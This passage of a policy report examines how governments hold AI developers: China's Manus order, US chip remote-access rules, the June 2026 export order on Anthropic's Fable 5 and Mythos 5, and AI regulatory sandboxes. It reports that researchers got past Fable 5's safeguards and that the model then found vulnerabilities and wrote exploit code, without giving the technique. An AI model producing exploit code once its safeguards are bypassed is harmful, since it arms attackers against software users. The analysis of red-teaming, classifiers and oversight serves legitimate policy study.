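Wendy Chang of the Mercator Institute for China Studies, quoted by eNCA, reads the crackdown as a message to China's technology leaders that Beijing will not tolerate attempts to bypass its rules. The crackdown will probably discourage some companies from copying Manus, but it also gives founders who haven't started yet a reason to leave earlier. According to Gordon, founders who build in China lose access to American money and chips, and those who move later risk a Chinese veto when they try to sell the company or list its shares. They may therefore set up in Singapore or the United States from the start, before there is any Chinese research for Beijing to claim.

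A country that regulates companies based on where they originated can therefore keep its existing companies but lose new ones because their founders start elsewhere. This loss is hard to measure for the same reason that nobody can count the founders who choose Texas over California.

Beijing appears to be aware of the problem and is adding controls at earlier stages. Bloomberg reported in April that China was considering requiring AI companies to get approval before taking American investment, and that ByteDance and Moonshot, the developer of the Kimi models, had received warnings. In September China introduced exit rules to protect technology secrets, which Radio Free Asia's *New rules to protect tech secrets could strand Taiwanese visitors in China* (2026) says could also affect visitors. Analysts linked the rules to China's AI rivalry with the United States. Each new control makes it harder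 for established companies to leave and gives founders less reason to start new ones in China.

### Renting chips that a company may not buy

A Chinese developer can use American chips without moving its headquarters. Since October 2022 the United States has restricted exports of the most advanced AI chips to China. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls at the Commerce Department, closed one way around this in November 2023. Since then, exporters have needed a licence to send such chips to any company whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China, even if the company receives them outside China, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig.

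Whether a sale needed a licence under the 2023 rule depended on who received the chips. Suppose a Malaysian company buys 5,000 Nvidia chips, installs them near Kuala Lumpur and rents them to a developer in Beijing. The sale would not have needed a licence, because the buyer is Malaysian and the chips never leave Malaysia. The developer sends its data and code over the internet and gets back a trained model.

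Some Chinese companies may have bought chips abroad as well. Quartz (2026) describes a Reuters report on whether Chinese developers with operations in countries like Malaysia obtained Nvidia's Blackwell chips through their subsidiaries without the licences they needed. In May 2025, the Trump administration said it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, a Biden-era system of worldwide chip licences. Some sellers may have thought that the licence requirement from 2023 had lapsed too. A year later, BIS (2026) issued guidance that the 2023 requirement had remained in force.

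American policy was not uniformly strict during this time. In January 2026 the government began reviewing licence applications for some chip exports to China case by case. The conditions in the Federal Register (2026) included a volume cap of half what the maker sold for use in the United States, and checks by the recipient to stop unauthorised parties from using the chips remotely.

### The rule of November 19, 2026

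The new rule regulates what a data centre does with its chips. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), anyone who exports, re-exports or transfers advanced American chips, anywhere in the world, needs a licence if they know the chips will go into a data centre that supplies "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo.

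Computing power counts as significant above 12 million units of total processing performance, which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia's H100, for some years the standard chip for training large models, has a rating of about 15,800, so reaching the threshold takes roughly 760 H100s, or about 330 of the newer B200s.

By a rough calculation, a developer with 760 H100s, just below that line, would need about a year to perform 10^25 operations, the EU's threshold for systemic risk, and more than ten years to reach the 10^26 operations in California's law. This assumes the chips run at 40% of their top speed, which is realistic for training. The rule therefore leaves room for research, small models and answering some users' queries, but hardly for training a frontier model.

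The rule also deals with several obvious ways around it:

- **Splitting the work.** Data centres that share resources and workloads through a network count as one. A developer could still rent 700 chips from each of ten unconnected operators, which would be useful for running a finished model but much less so for training one, since the chips have to exchange data constantly.
- **Changing the use later.** A data centre that bought its chips for Malaysian customers needs a licence before it switches them to Chinese ones above the threshold.
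- **Building the chips into a foreign product.** American export law normally ignores a small share of American content in foreign goods. That exception does not apply here.

Data centres that already supplied Chinese companies above the threshold must get a licence within 90 days, by February 17, 2027, or "face future export restrictions". An American agency expects this threat to influence even a data centre in Malaysia that it cannot inspect, because the operator will need new chips every few years and the United States controls nearly all the best ones.

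The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, on the grounds that buyers there might pass them on. Qualifying companies with American headquarters are exempt, though the exporters must report the shipments. A qualifying American cloud company can therefore equip a data centre in Johor without a licence, while a Malaysian competitor has to apply for one. This burdens local industry in all five countries, including companies that have never had a Chinese customer.

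BIS (2026) says the rule is meant to stop anyone from getting around the existing restrictions through remote computing in third countries. In Lancieri's game, this corresponds to the government responding to evasion by extending the law's reach. BIS said that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations who had "never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS". Morrison Foerster adds that the rule contains contestable claims about whether earlier rentals to Chinese companies were legal, so some data centres may face questions about what they did before November.

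Enforcement will depend on what data centre operators know about their customers. A Chinese developer could rent through a reseller in Dubai, and the operator might see only the reseller's name. A developer could also move its headquarters, as Manus did. The American rule depends on where the customer and its ultimate parent are based, so it would not cover a company that had truly become Singaporean. But China might still consider that company Chinese. After the Manus order, a developer that moves to satisfy one government gives the other a reason to intervene.

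### What Moonshot expects to lose

Moonshot expects that losing this access completely would double the time between its major releases, to a year or more, according to unnamed sources cited in *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, 2026).

Such a forecast is hard to check, and a company that hopes for looser rules has a reason to be pessimistic. It also describes the worst case, since computing below the threshold remains available, BIS can grant licences, and Moonshot can use Chinese chips and any American ones it can import. Even under this forecast, progress would slow but not end. A delay of six months per model would matter a good deal to a government that cares about its lead, but for a government worried about what a model can do once it exists, the delay is useful only if somebody uses the time to prepare.

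### China's draft controls on AI exports

China proposed its own export controls on October 16, 2026, about two months after Manus announced its separation from Meta. The draft lists 23 AI technologies, including some involving models, agents and computing clusters, as AsiaOne reports in *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). A company would need a licence to deploy a restricted model on overseas servers.

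The exemptions are wide. Foreigners could still use Chinese models through websites, apps and programming interfaces. The controls would not cover technology already public through open-source releases or research papers, and new open-source exports would have a simpler licensing procedure. The commerce ministry said that most AI technology would remain freely exportable and that one of its aims was to prevent misuse. Until the list is final, companies have to register exports of the listed technologies in advance, so they cannot simply rush them through, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026).

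If these controls had existed in 2025, Manus might have needed a licence to move its technology to Singapore, months before Meta made an offer. That would have been fairer to both companies than an order to reverse a completed sale. Whether the list would have covered Manus's software depends on technical definitions, but founders can check a list before they act, and the security review gave Manus no comparable warning.

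The draft could also affect developers that rent chips abroad. A company that trains or runs a restricted model in a Malaysian data centre has to store the weights there, which may count as deploying the model overseas. The data centre would then need American permission for the chips, and its customer would need Chinese permission for the model. Serving foreign users from inside China avoids the Chinese requirement but limits the developer to the chips it has in China.

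The draft makes it easier to publish a model's weights than to sell a private copy to a foreign company. That suits an industrial policy that has helped Chinese open models spread around the world. For safety, publishing should be the harder of the two, because a developer cannot recall published weights. The United States has also loosened its controls on weights. Five months after Washington used export law to restrict Anthropic's models, the November rule formally deleted an export category for model weights that the AI Diffusion Rule had created.

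### What a safety regulator could borrow

A safety law could apply based on a developer's origin, requiring any company that did substantial research in a country to test its later models, wherever it moves its headquarters. An established developer would then gain little by leaving. But a court order works against a developer abroad only if it still has people, money or business partners at home, and the pressure that seems to have worked on Manus included keeping its founders in the country. Few democracies could do that to enforce a testing requirement, or should want to. They would have to rely on property and contracts, which a determined company can move before the law takes effect.

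Chips give a regulator a stronger hold, because a frontier developer has to keep buying or renting them. The November rule uses that hold to restrict customers by nationality, regardless of conduct, so a supplier needs a licence to serve a careful Chinese laboratory but not a reckless American one. The same licences could promote safety if they depended on whether the customer had tested its models and protected their weights. Either way, data centres would have to identify their large customers, a duty that California dropped along with SB 1047. However, only the United States and a few allies that make chips or chip-making machines could impose such a condition on the rest of the world, and it would give Chinese developers another reason to switch to Chinese chips.

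The Manus case also shows the harm in deciding late and without giving reasons. Meta and Manus could not have designed their deal to meet an unpublished standard, and other companies cannot tell from a one-line order how much Chinese research is too much. Zhou advises investors to assess the risk of a security review before they sign, and some will drop harmless deals to be safe. A safety regulator that had to stop a model after release would cause similar disruption for everyone who had built on it. Review before release is less disruptive, if developers know in advance what they must show.

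## The American order against Anthropic's models and the offers from Europe

On June 12, 2026, three days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, the US Commerce Department used export law to bar foreigners from both models, and Anthropic switched them off for everyone. The department lifted the order on June 30. By then an Austrian official had proposed bringing the company to Europe, and Britain had reportedly approached it in April. Anthropic stayed in San Francisco. Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, argues that a frontier developer probably could not leave the United States. If so, lawmakers can largely ignore threats to move abroad, but a company that the government treats badly also cannot escape by moving.

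### The dispute with the Pentagon

Anthropic's terms for national security customers prohibited using Claude for "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans". In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the Pentagon to write "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. On February 24 Hegseth gave Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, three days to accept that wording, and the company refused on February 26, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which takes these dates from a court opinion.

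Anthropic lost a government contract, and President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using its models, according to Kahn's *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (2026). In March Hegseth designated the company a supply chain risk under two laws, and the Pentagon gave its offices at most 180 days to remove Claude. Hegseth also barred military contractors from doing any business with Anthropic. The company says the designation cost it billions of dollars in sales, according to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

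The courts have split over the two designations. In March Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco temporarily blocked one of them. According to the German broadcaster DW, Lin thought the government was free to stop buying Claude but seemed to be punishing the company for its public criticism. In August she struck that designation down as "unlawful retaliation", according to Kelley (2026), in *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*. She also blocked the government-wide ban and the order to contractors. A month later an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The majority accepted Hegseth's argument that an overly restricted model might shut down during a military operation. Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case. On November 20 Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s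 Case Next?*, wrote that the court would probably agree.

In this dispute Anthropic had set the safety restriction and the American government wanted it removed. Moving abroad would not have helped the company, because the Pentagon's power came from being a customer, and a foreign company would hardly have found it easier to sell to the American military on its own terms. But other governments learned from the dispute that a leading developer was on bad terms with the American government.

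### The order of June 12

On June 2 Trump signed an executive order that set up a voluntary system for developers to offer the government their most advanced models for up to 30 days before releasing them to trusted partners. A week later Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share the same underlying model. Fable 5 has strong safeguards against misuse for hacking and was open to the public. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and went only to selected organisations in Project Glasswing, a programme for securing important software. On June 10 Amodei published an essay that called for "mandatory testing by a qualified third party", as Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook* notes.

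Two days later, at 5:21 p.m., Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department requiring it to get a licence before giving any foreign national, inside or outside the United States, access to either model. The requirement also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. The letter did not explain the security concern in detail.

The concern came from Amazon, an investor in Anthropic and one of its main suppliers of computing. Amazon's researchers had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards, and the model had identified several software vulnerabilities for them and written code showing how an attacker could exploit one. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) gives two accounts of what followed. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, said that the technique could help make a working cyber weapon. He also said that officials had asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw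 the model, and had turned to export law only when it refused. Anthropic replied that the technique was narrow and that the vulnerabilities were minor and already known.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) later reported that all eight other models the company tested on the exploit, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese Kimi K2.7, could produce the same demonstration. If that is right, attackers could get elsewhere anything the order kept from them. But Anthropic ran these tests itself, and they cover only the examples in Amazon's report. Someone might have used the same technique to get more dangerous help from Fable 5 than Amazon's researchers did.

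Jeffrey Kessler, who runs export controls at the Commerce Department, told Congress that the order was based on the government's own evaluation of the risks and "wasn't based on a phone call" from Amazon's chief executive, according to S&P Global. He pointed to the department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Anthropic says researchers at the same centre have since tested both the old and the new safeguards and found them extraordinarily strong. Both statements can be true, because good safeguards can still leave a risk that an official finds unacceptable, but they make the urgency of June 12 harder to understand.

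### How using a model at home can count as an export

American export law treats the release of controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States as an export to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residence. Under this deemed-export rule, a company that lets an Indian engineer on a temporary work visa read controlled source code in San Francisco has exported the code to India. An Indian colleague who is a lawful permanent resident of the United States can read the same code freely.

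Anthropic had no reliable way to apply this distinction to its users. An internet address may show that someone is in Boston, but not whether that person is American. The problem was worse with business customers, many of which had built Claude into their own software. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* warned these companies that they might have to check the nationality of every employee and contractor whose requests reached the model, even through an automated tool. The order took effect at once, so Anthropic cut off all its customers' access to the models that evening.

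Lawyers doubt that giving someone access to a model is an export. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that a user sends a question and receives an answer without seeing the weights or the source code. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) cites three Commerce Department opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, under which remote use of cloud software is not an export. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export law to remote access, which would have been unnecessary if the law already covered it.

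The government's best reply is that access may eventually transfer part of the technology through distillation. But a determined engineer can similarly reconstruct source code from the version of a program that a computer runs, and the deemed-export rule still does not cover that version.

The Commerce Department also relied on a provision about military intelligence in certain countries, including China and Russia, to restrict foreigners generally, including Canadians and Japanese. Rozenshtein called the legal authority plausible, but he said so the day before Bloomberg published the letter. The legal case was clearest for Anthropic's foreign employees, since some of them work directly with the weights. Rozenshtein noted that barring them could exclude the researchers needed to fix the flaw. On June 23 an American customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order, but the government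 lifted it a week later, which removed much of the reason for a court to decide whether it was legal.

### From the partial reopening to the lifting

The order restricted the two models for 18 days, and the government reopened the more dangerous one first.

| Dates | Who could use Fable 5 | Who could use Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| June 9 to 12 | The public | Selected Glasswing partners |
| June 12 to 26 | No customers | No customers |
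| June 26 to 30 | No customers | Approved American organisations, including their foreign staff |
| From July 1 | The public worldwide | Approved American organisations, with talks on wider access |

Mythos 5 came back first because its users were few and known, so officials could judge them one by one, which they could not do with the public. The organisations approved on June 26 run or defend critical infrastructure. The letter approving them also let Anthropic's foreign employees work with Mythos 5 again. On the same day, OpenAI also limited its new GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request.

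To get the order lifted, Anthropic trained a classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, to recognise the technique in Amazon's report. It blocks the technique in over 99% of cases, but it also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity and work with the government on protocols for future models. Lutnick kept the right to reimpose the controls if the company broke its promises or circumstances changed (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*).

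The government therefore got several things that safety laws usually require, including earlier access to new models for its testers. Most of these were commitments by a single company, and no statute lets the public enforce them. Meanwhile, the cyber defenders who used Mythos 5 lost access to it for two weeks.

### What Britain and Austria could offer

In April, after Anthropic's clash with the Pentagon, the press reported that British officials hoped to attract more of the company's business. The reported proposals included larger offices and a dual listing, under which Anthropic's shares would trade on exchanges in both London and the United States.

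Neither proposal would have protected Anthropic from the American government. With a second listing, Anthropic would still be an American company, and it would have a second set of disclosure rules to follow. A larger British office would have helped even less in June, when the order barred Anthropic's British employees from using the models it had just released.

On June 28 Austria's government published a letter from Alexander Pröll, the state secretary for digitalisation, to the EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen. Pröll proposed exploring the "strategic establishment and participation" of Anthropic in the EU and offered it legal certainty, market access, capital and suitable values. The Express Tribune's *Austria urges Europe to host Anthropic following US curbs on AI access* (2026) notes that Pröll did not explain how this could happen and expected people to doubt that it could.

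Anthropic already had most of what Pröll offered. It could sell in the EU without moving there, and it was not short of capital. It lacked legal certainty in the United States, which no European government can provide. Sending Fable 5's weights to Vienna while the order was in force would have been an export, so Anthropic would have needed a licence from the US government to do it.

Two days after the letter, the Commerce Department lifted the order, which removed the urgency. In November Anthropic listed its shares on Nasdaq, the American exchange, and raised $81.3 billion, a record, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). There has been no sign of a London listing or a European headquarters.

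The order probably affected Europe's plans for its own industry more. On June 14 the European Commission said that such measures should not discriminate against partners and that Europe needed more technological sovereignty, according to News.at's *EU-Kommission prüft Folgen von KI-Beschränkung für Anthropic* (2026). Some European lawmakers called the American power a "kill switch". Christakis rejects that reading in *The Anthropic episode*, arguing that the order may have responded to a real security concern and was not a deliberate move against Europe. A hospital in Lyon that depends on an American model would face the same interruption whatever the motive for the order.

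### Why a frontier developer probably cannot leave

Redwood Research's *Frontier AI companies probably can't leave the US*, written after the Pentagon dispute but before the June order, considers what a company would need to do to end the American government's power over it. The company would have to move its chips, staff, money and model weights abroad and stop using American cloud services.

Chips are the largest obstacle. Moving an advanced chip out of the country counts as an export even if the owner stays the same, and the president can tighten the licence rules without Congress. Smugglers typically move a few thousand chips at a time, while a frontier developer would need millions. At 3,000 chips a shipment, moving one million would take more than 300 shipments. Buying replacements would not work either, because chip makers depend on American equipment and software, and Washington could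 threaten to cut off any that supplied the company.

The next obstacle is financial. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) lets the president freeze assets and block transactions that involve a foreign interest if there is an "unusual and extraordinary threat" from abroad. Relocating requires leases, transfers and contracts with foreigners, all of which the president could block. The company would lose its American investors and bank accounts. Almost every large foreign bank would be afraid to serve the company because these banks also do business in the United States.

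Redwood Research expects the government to stop the model weights from leaving the country too. A company that moved without them could try to rebuild its models from what its staff remembered, but it would fall behind its competitors. If it took the weights secretly, investigators would notice a very capable model appearing abroad without the long training that normally produces one.

All this assumes that the government would act. Redwood Research likens a frontier developer leaving the country to the arms maker Lockheed Martin announcing a move to Canada. Democrats and Republicans both treat leadership in AI as a matter of national security, and a president could block a departure much more easily than nationalise the company, which would need Congress.

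### Objections to the argument

The argument is weakest for model weights. The Biden administration's licence category for them was never enforced, so a company could probably have copied its weights to a server in Toronto in the spring of 2026 without breaking any export rule. IEEPA also has an exception for "informational materials", and the customer who sued in June argues that it covers AI models. But the Commerce Department can close such a gap quickly. In June it imposed a licence requirement on two named models with a single letter, so a lawful transfer could have become a crime later the same day.

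A company might also leave slowly. It could open foreign offices, hire there and put each new data centre abroad, and no single step would look like a departure. Computing grows so fast that the company's existing American chips would soon be a small share of its total. If a developer with 80% of its computing in the United States doubled its total every year and put all the growth elsewhere, the American share would fall to 40% after one year and 20% after two.

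A gradual departure is the most realistic way out, and data centres in the Gulf and elsewhere make it easier. But the developer would still need new American-designed chips every year, and the rule of November 2026 gives the American government more control over which foreign data centres get them. Long contracts also tie Anthropic to Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which must obey American law wherever their servers are. The Biden administration required companies to keep at least half of their computing in the United States, and a later president could bring that rule back. Leaving gradually would therefore require several years without objection from any administration.

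Redwood Research argues that the United States could still act against an American company that moved to an allied country such as Canada or Britain, though it might be more reluctant to punish an ally than a rival. It has pressured allies before, for example to enforce chip controls against China and sanctions against Iran, and it could prosecute the company's leaders without punishing the host. Few countries have enough money, electricity and independence to resist, and those that come closest have their own plans for regulating AI. A host might gain independence once it had an extremely powerful model, but the United States would have strong reason to act before then.

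Another objection is that the American government may be more permissive than Redwood Research assumes. The Trump administration has allowed sales of advanced chips to China, so it might let a company leave. Redwood Research answers that chip sales earn money for American companies, while a departure would earn them nothing and would be hard to reverse. The June order supports this answer, since the same administration stopped Britons from using an American model. But the administration had been fighting publicly with Anthropic for months, and might be more relaxed about a company it liked.

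Staff are the hardest part of an AI developer to keep in the United States. Redwood Research accepts that engineers can move abroad and join foreign companies, as former employees of Meta and Google DeepMind did when they started Mistral in France. A few departures a year will not relocate a frontier developer, but they can help create a competitor outside American control. Gary Marcus, a critic of the AI industry quoted by Kahn, expected the June order to persuade many Chinese-born researchers to go home.

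The argument also depends on why a company wants to leave. Redwood Research describes a company trying to escape a hostile government. One that only wanted to avoid a duty on firms headquartered in the United States could move its legal seat to Dublin and keep its American chips, cloud services and banks. The American government would still have power over it, but the law would no longer apply, so someone in the government would have to decide to stop the move. A president who disliked the law might not do so. Export controls are therefore a poor substitute for a duty that covers anyone who sells in the United States.

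### What threats to relocate are worth

If Redwood Research is mostly right, members of Congress can discount a warning that strict federal rules will drive the leading developers abroad. In the earlier example, the firm would now lose most of its business by moving, rather than $120 million. China used different powers to reverse the sale of Manus, and the American and Chinese governments now both treat their leading AI companies as assets that should stay in the country.

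A developer can still credibly threaten to delay a product, put its next data centre in another country or spend less on research at home, because none of these would provoke an emergency response. Start-ups can also leave, since they own few chips and attract little attention, so a rule that applies to them deserves more caution than one for companies with billions in revenue. The argument also doesn't cover moves between American states, which export law does not restrict.

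A company that cannot leave has less protection against unfair treatment. Governments normally have some reason to be fair because they could lose an industry, but that reason is weak here, so Anthropic had to rely on the courts and on negotiation. The courts took about five months to reach a final ruling on the first designation, and no company could wait that long for its newest product. When it asked for the rehearing, Anthropic argued that the appeals ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*.

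### Standing rules and sudden orders

Many technology investors had supported Trump in 2024 because they expected lighter regulation. *Silicon Valley paid to kill AI regulation* (Constantin, 2026) reports that by late June 2026, executives at frontier developers were telling Politico that the administration's improvised controls did more damage than anything Biden had proposed. OpenAI's Sam Altman wrote that the process was not quite "optimal". Anthropic asked for rules passed by Congress that would apply equally to all frontier developers.

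A hypothetical example shows when a company might prefer a strict rule to unpredictable orders. Suppose a new model earns $10 million a day. A rule that delays every launch by 30 days for a government review costs the company $300 million per launch. Without the review, officials interrupt one launch in five for 20 days, which costs $200 million in lost sales each time, or an average of $40 million per launch. The company should prefer the review only if each interruption also causes more than $1.3 billion in other losses, for a total above $1.5 billion.

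After an order like the American one, customers who have built a product on a model may switch to a supplier that seems safer, and investors may pay less for the shares. Anthropic's last funding round before the order valued it at $965 billion, so a fall of less than 0.2% would have been enough to cost its owners more than $1.3 billion. Executives also have more self-interested reasons to ask for standing rules, since they can lobby over the text of a bill and had no such opportunity with the June letter.

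Predictability affects safety as well as cost. A company can prepare for a published standard by testing its model and fixing what it finds, but other developers could not learn from the June letter how good their safeguards had to be. According to Rozenshtein, the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar hacking ability. Developers may also have learned to publish less about their models' risks, since candour could make an order more likely. Anthropic had called Mythos too dangerous for general release, and the cybersecurity researcher Peter Girnus, quoted by Kahn, thought the government had taken the company at its word.

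Sudden restrictions also push foreign customers towards other suppliers. In CSIS's *Anthropic and the Export Control Dilemma*, William Reinsch, a former head of American export controls, lists earlier examples, including night vision equipment, satellites and encryption. Strict American controls on each encouraged other countries to develop their own versions. Reinsch does not think loose controls work either, because they let the technology reach hostile states. He also doubts that any technical fix to a model will be permanent.

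That doubt is a good reason to keep emergency powers. Testers cannot find every flaw before release, and an attacker may need only days to use one they missed. CEPA criticised the June order as a blunt instrument but accepts that voluntary frameworks may need to be backed by coercive tools. Amodei also supported a power to block dangerous models in his essay, with protection against political favouritism. Few people in this debate want to abolish the power, and most of the disagreement is about who can use it, on what evidence and for how long.

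A common measure of severity would help officials judge the evidence. Anthropic is drafting a scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others for techniques that get past a model's safeguards. The scale would rate how much ability a technique adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how little effort it takes to use and how easily others could find it. By Anthropic's account, Amazon's technique would score low on the first two. It might score high on the others, since it essentially meant asking the model to read some code and fix the flaws. Officials would still have to decide how to weigh the scores, and they have reason to be wary of a scale written by the companies it would apply to.

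A legislature could allow orders as fast as the June one but less arbitrary. The FRONTIER Act's suspension power, with its written findings and quick hearings, is one example. Officials should also have to apply the same test to every model with similar abilities. The act's provisional orders would lapse after 45 days, which is more than twice as long as Anthropic and the government needed to settle their dispute.

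## Supervised exemptions for new products: regulatory sandboxes

A government that worries about losing developers can relax some rules for one product and keep them for everyone else. A regulatory sandbox does this for a limited time while a firm tests its product under a regulator's supervision. The idea comes from British financial regulation, where economists found that participating firms raised more money. AI sandboxes are newer, and although Utah has several products in testing, most of the other schemes have no known participants or have not opened.

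### Britain's sandbox for financial firms

The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates financial firms in Britain, announced the first regulatory sandbox in November 2015. *Regulatory sandboxes and fintech funding* (Cornelli, Doerr and colleagues, 2020) describes how it works. A firm applies with a plan for its test. The FCA checks that the innovation is genuine and would benefit British consumers, that the firm needs the FCA's help, and that the firm can protect and compensate its test customers. By July 2019, 375 firms had applied and the FCA had accepted 118 of them, in five groups.

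Each firm gets a case officer, who helps design the test and explains which rules apply. The firm then tries its product on a limited number of customers for six months and reports regularly to the FCA. At the end it submits a final report, leaves the sandbox and can apply for permanent authorisation.

The British sandbox relaxes the rules less than its name suggests. Firms need authorisation before they start testing, and they mostly gain advice and easier paperwork. The FCA does not insure their customers against losses, and it excludes some activities, including taking deposits and underwriting insurance.

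### Whether the sandbox helped firms raise money

Cornelli and colleagues followed 56 start-ups from 2014 to mid-2019 and compared each firm's fundraising before and after it entered the sandbox with that of firms that entered later. In the two years after entering, firms raised about $700,000 (15%) more capital. Their chance of raising any money in a given quarter rose by 3.1 percentage points, about half the 6.1% average.

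The FCA picks promising firms, which might have raised more money even without the sandbox. The economists therefore limited their main comparison to firms that the FCA eventually accepted, so all of them had passed the same selection. They also found that firms in different groups were broadly similar, and that the early entrants had not been raising more than the others before they joined.

The economists also matched 54 sandbox firms with 158 firms outside it of similar age, industry, location and stage of business, and found almost the same increase. By early 2022, about 75% of the sandbox firms were still operating, compared with 60% of the matched firms. The economists then compared investors in the same firm at the same time, and found that foreign and first-time investors increased their funding more than others did. A firm that had simply improved would probably have attracted more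 money from all investors, so the difference suggests that the FCA's supervision reassured those who knew the firm least.

Entry was still not random, as Cornelli and colleagues acknowledge. A firm might apply just when its product is ready, or delay asking investors for money until the FCA accepts it. The FCA does not publish the names of rejected firms, so the economists could not compare them with firms that were narrowly accepted. The effect was strongest in the first year and had faded after about two years. This could be because FCA acceptance reassured investors, or because firms had timed their fundraising to follow it.

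The 15% figure is less certain than the direction of the effect. Firms raised nothing in 94% of quarters, and the economists handled the zeros by analysing the logarithm of one plus the amount raised. With so many zeros, the estimate depends on the unit of money. Going from nothing to $1 million adds 0.69 to this measure if the unit is a million dollars, but 13.8 if the unit is one dollar. A separate test on the amounts themselves also found an increase.

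Young and small firms gained most from the sandbox. Firms whose chief executive had a background in law or finance gained about half as much as others, probably because they needed the case officer less. A sandbox may therefore offset some of the fixed compliance costs that favour large companies. Hellmann, Montag and Vulkan (2022), in *The Impact of the Regulatory Sandbox on the FinTech Industry*, also found benefits beyond the participants. But Cornelli and colleagues could not measure the effect on consumers or financial stability, so their study cannot show whether the sandbox made finance safer.

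### How Utah relaxes a rule for one company

Utah's sandbox goes further than the FCA's because officials can agree not to enforce a rule. The state's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy negotiates a separate agreement with each company, and the agency that regulates the industry has to sign it too. Any company that uses AI and has or plans to have customers in Utah can apply if a state rule hinders it.

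The office's *Regulatory Relief Process* sets out eight steps. The company starts with an informal conversation and a proposal of up to ten pages. If the office is interested, the company writes a much longer proposal, which outside experts review. Officials then try out the product, look for ways to make it fail and read the company's insurance and privacy policies before either side signs an agreement. The relief can be an exemption, a cap on penalties or a period in which to correct mistakes. Digital Policy Alert's *Adopted Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Regulatory Mitigation Agreement with ElizaChat* describes relief of the last kind, which gave ElizaChat, a mental health app for teenagers, 30 days to correct the problem if it had conversations that require a therapist's licence.

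The best-known agreement is with Doctronic, a company whose AI renews prescriptions. Renewing a prescription normally requires a licence, which a computer program cannot hold. Under the agreement, which the parties signed in October 2025, Utah's licensing division does not enforce that requirement for 12 months (Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC*, 2026). The AI can renew only about 190 listed medicines, for 30, 60 or 90 days, and only if a licensed professional has already prescribed them. It cannot change a dose or renew a controlled substance.

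A patient proves their identity and photographs the pill bottle. The system checks the prescription against a national database, asks about side effects and other medicines, and either approves the renewal or passes the case to a doctor. Supervision was to loosen in three phases:

| Phase | Patients | Doctors' review |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | First 250 | Every renewal, before it goes to the pharmacy |
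| 2 | Next 1,000 | Every renewal, afterwards |
| 3 | All later patients | 5% to 10% of renewals each month |

The office later made the first phase stricter. The AI can now send renewals for a group of medicines straight to a pharmacist only after 250 prescriptions in that group have been reviewed and the office has approved the change.

The waiver removes a penalty that the state could have imposed, but patients keep every legal remedy they would otherwise have. Doctronic must protect the state against claims arising from the pilot. According to the office's *Frequently Asked Questions*, companies must also carry malpractice insurance that covers the AI or set aside their own money for claims, and they cannot broadly disclaim responsibility for medical harm.

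Either side can end the agreement at any time, and the ordinary rule then applies again. The office can grant up to two extensions of 12 months each. A company that wants to continue after that needs the legislature or the relevant agency to change the rule, and the pilot is supposed to supply the evidence for that decision.

### What Utah has learned so far

Doctronic sends the office monthly reports on how many renewals the AI approved and refused, how often doctors agreed with it, and any complaints or harm. After about three months of operation, the office wrote in *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* that neither the company nor the public had reported a serious safety incident. Where the AI and the doctors disagreed, Doctronic rated the risk as minor to moderate at most. Outside testers had found ways a hostile user might exploit the system. The pilot was still in its first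 phase, and the office had no robust evidence that patients benefited.

Even if doctors found no serious mistakes in the first two phases, there would still be considerable doubt about the AI's error rate. Suppose they checked one renewal for each of 1,250 patients and found no serious mistakes. The true rate could still be as high as 0.24%, an upper limit that statisticians estimate at 95% confidence by dividing three by the number of cases. If the AI then handled 100,000 renewals a year, that rate would mean 240 serious mistakes annually. Doctors make mistakes too, so the office now expects companies to report both how often the AI disagrees with doctors and how often doctors disagree with each other.

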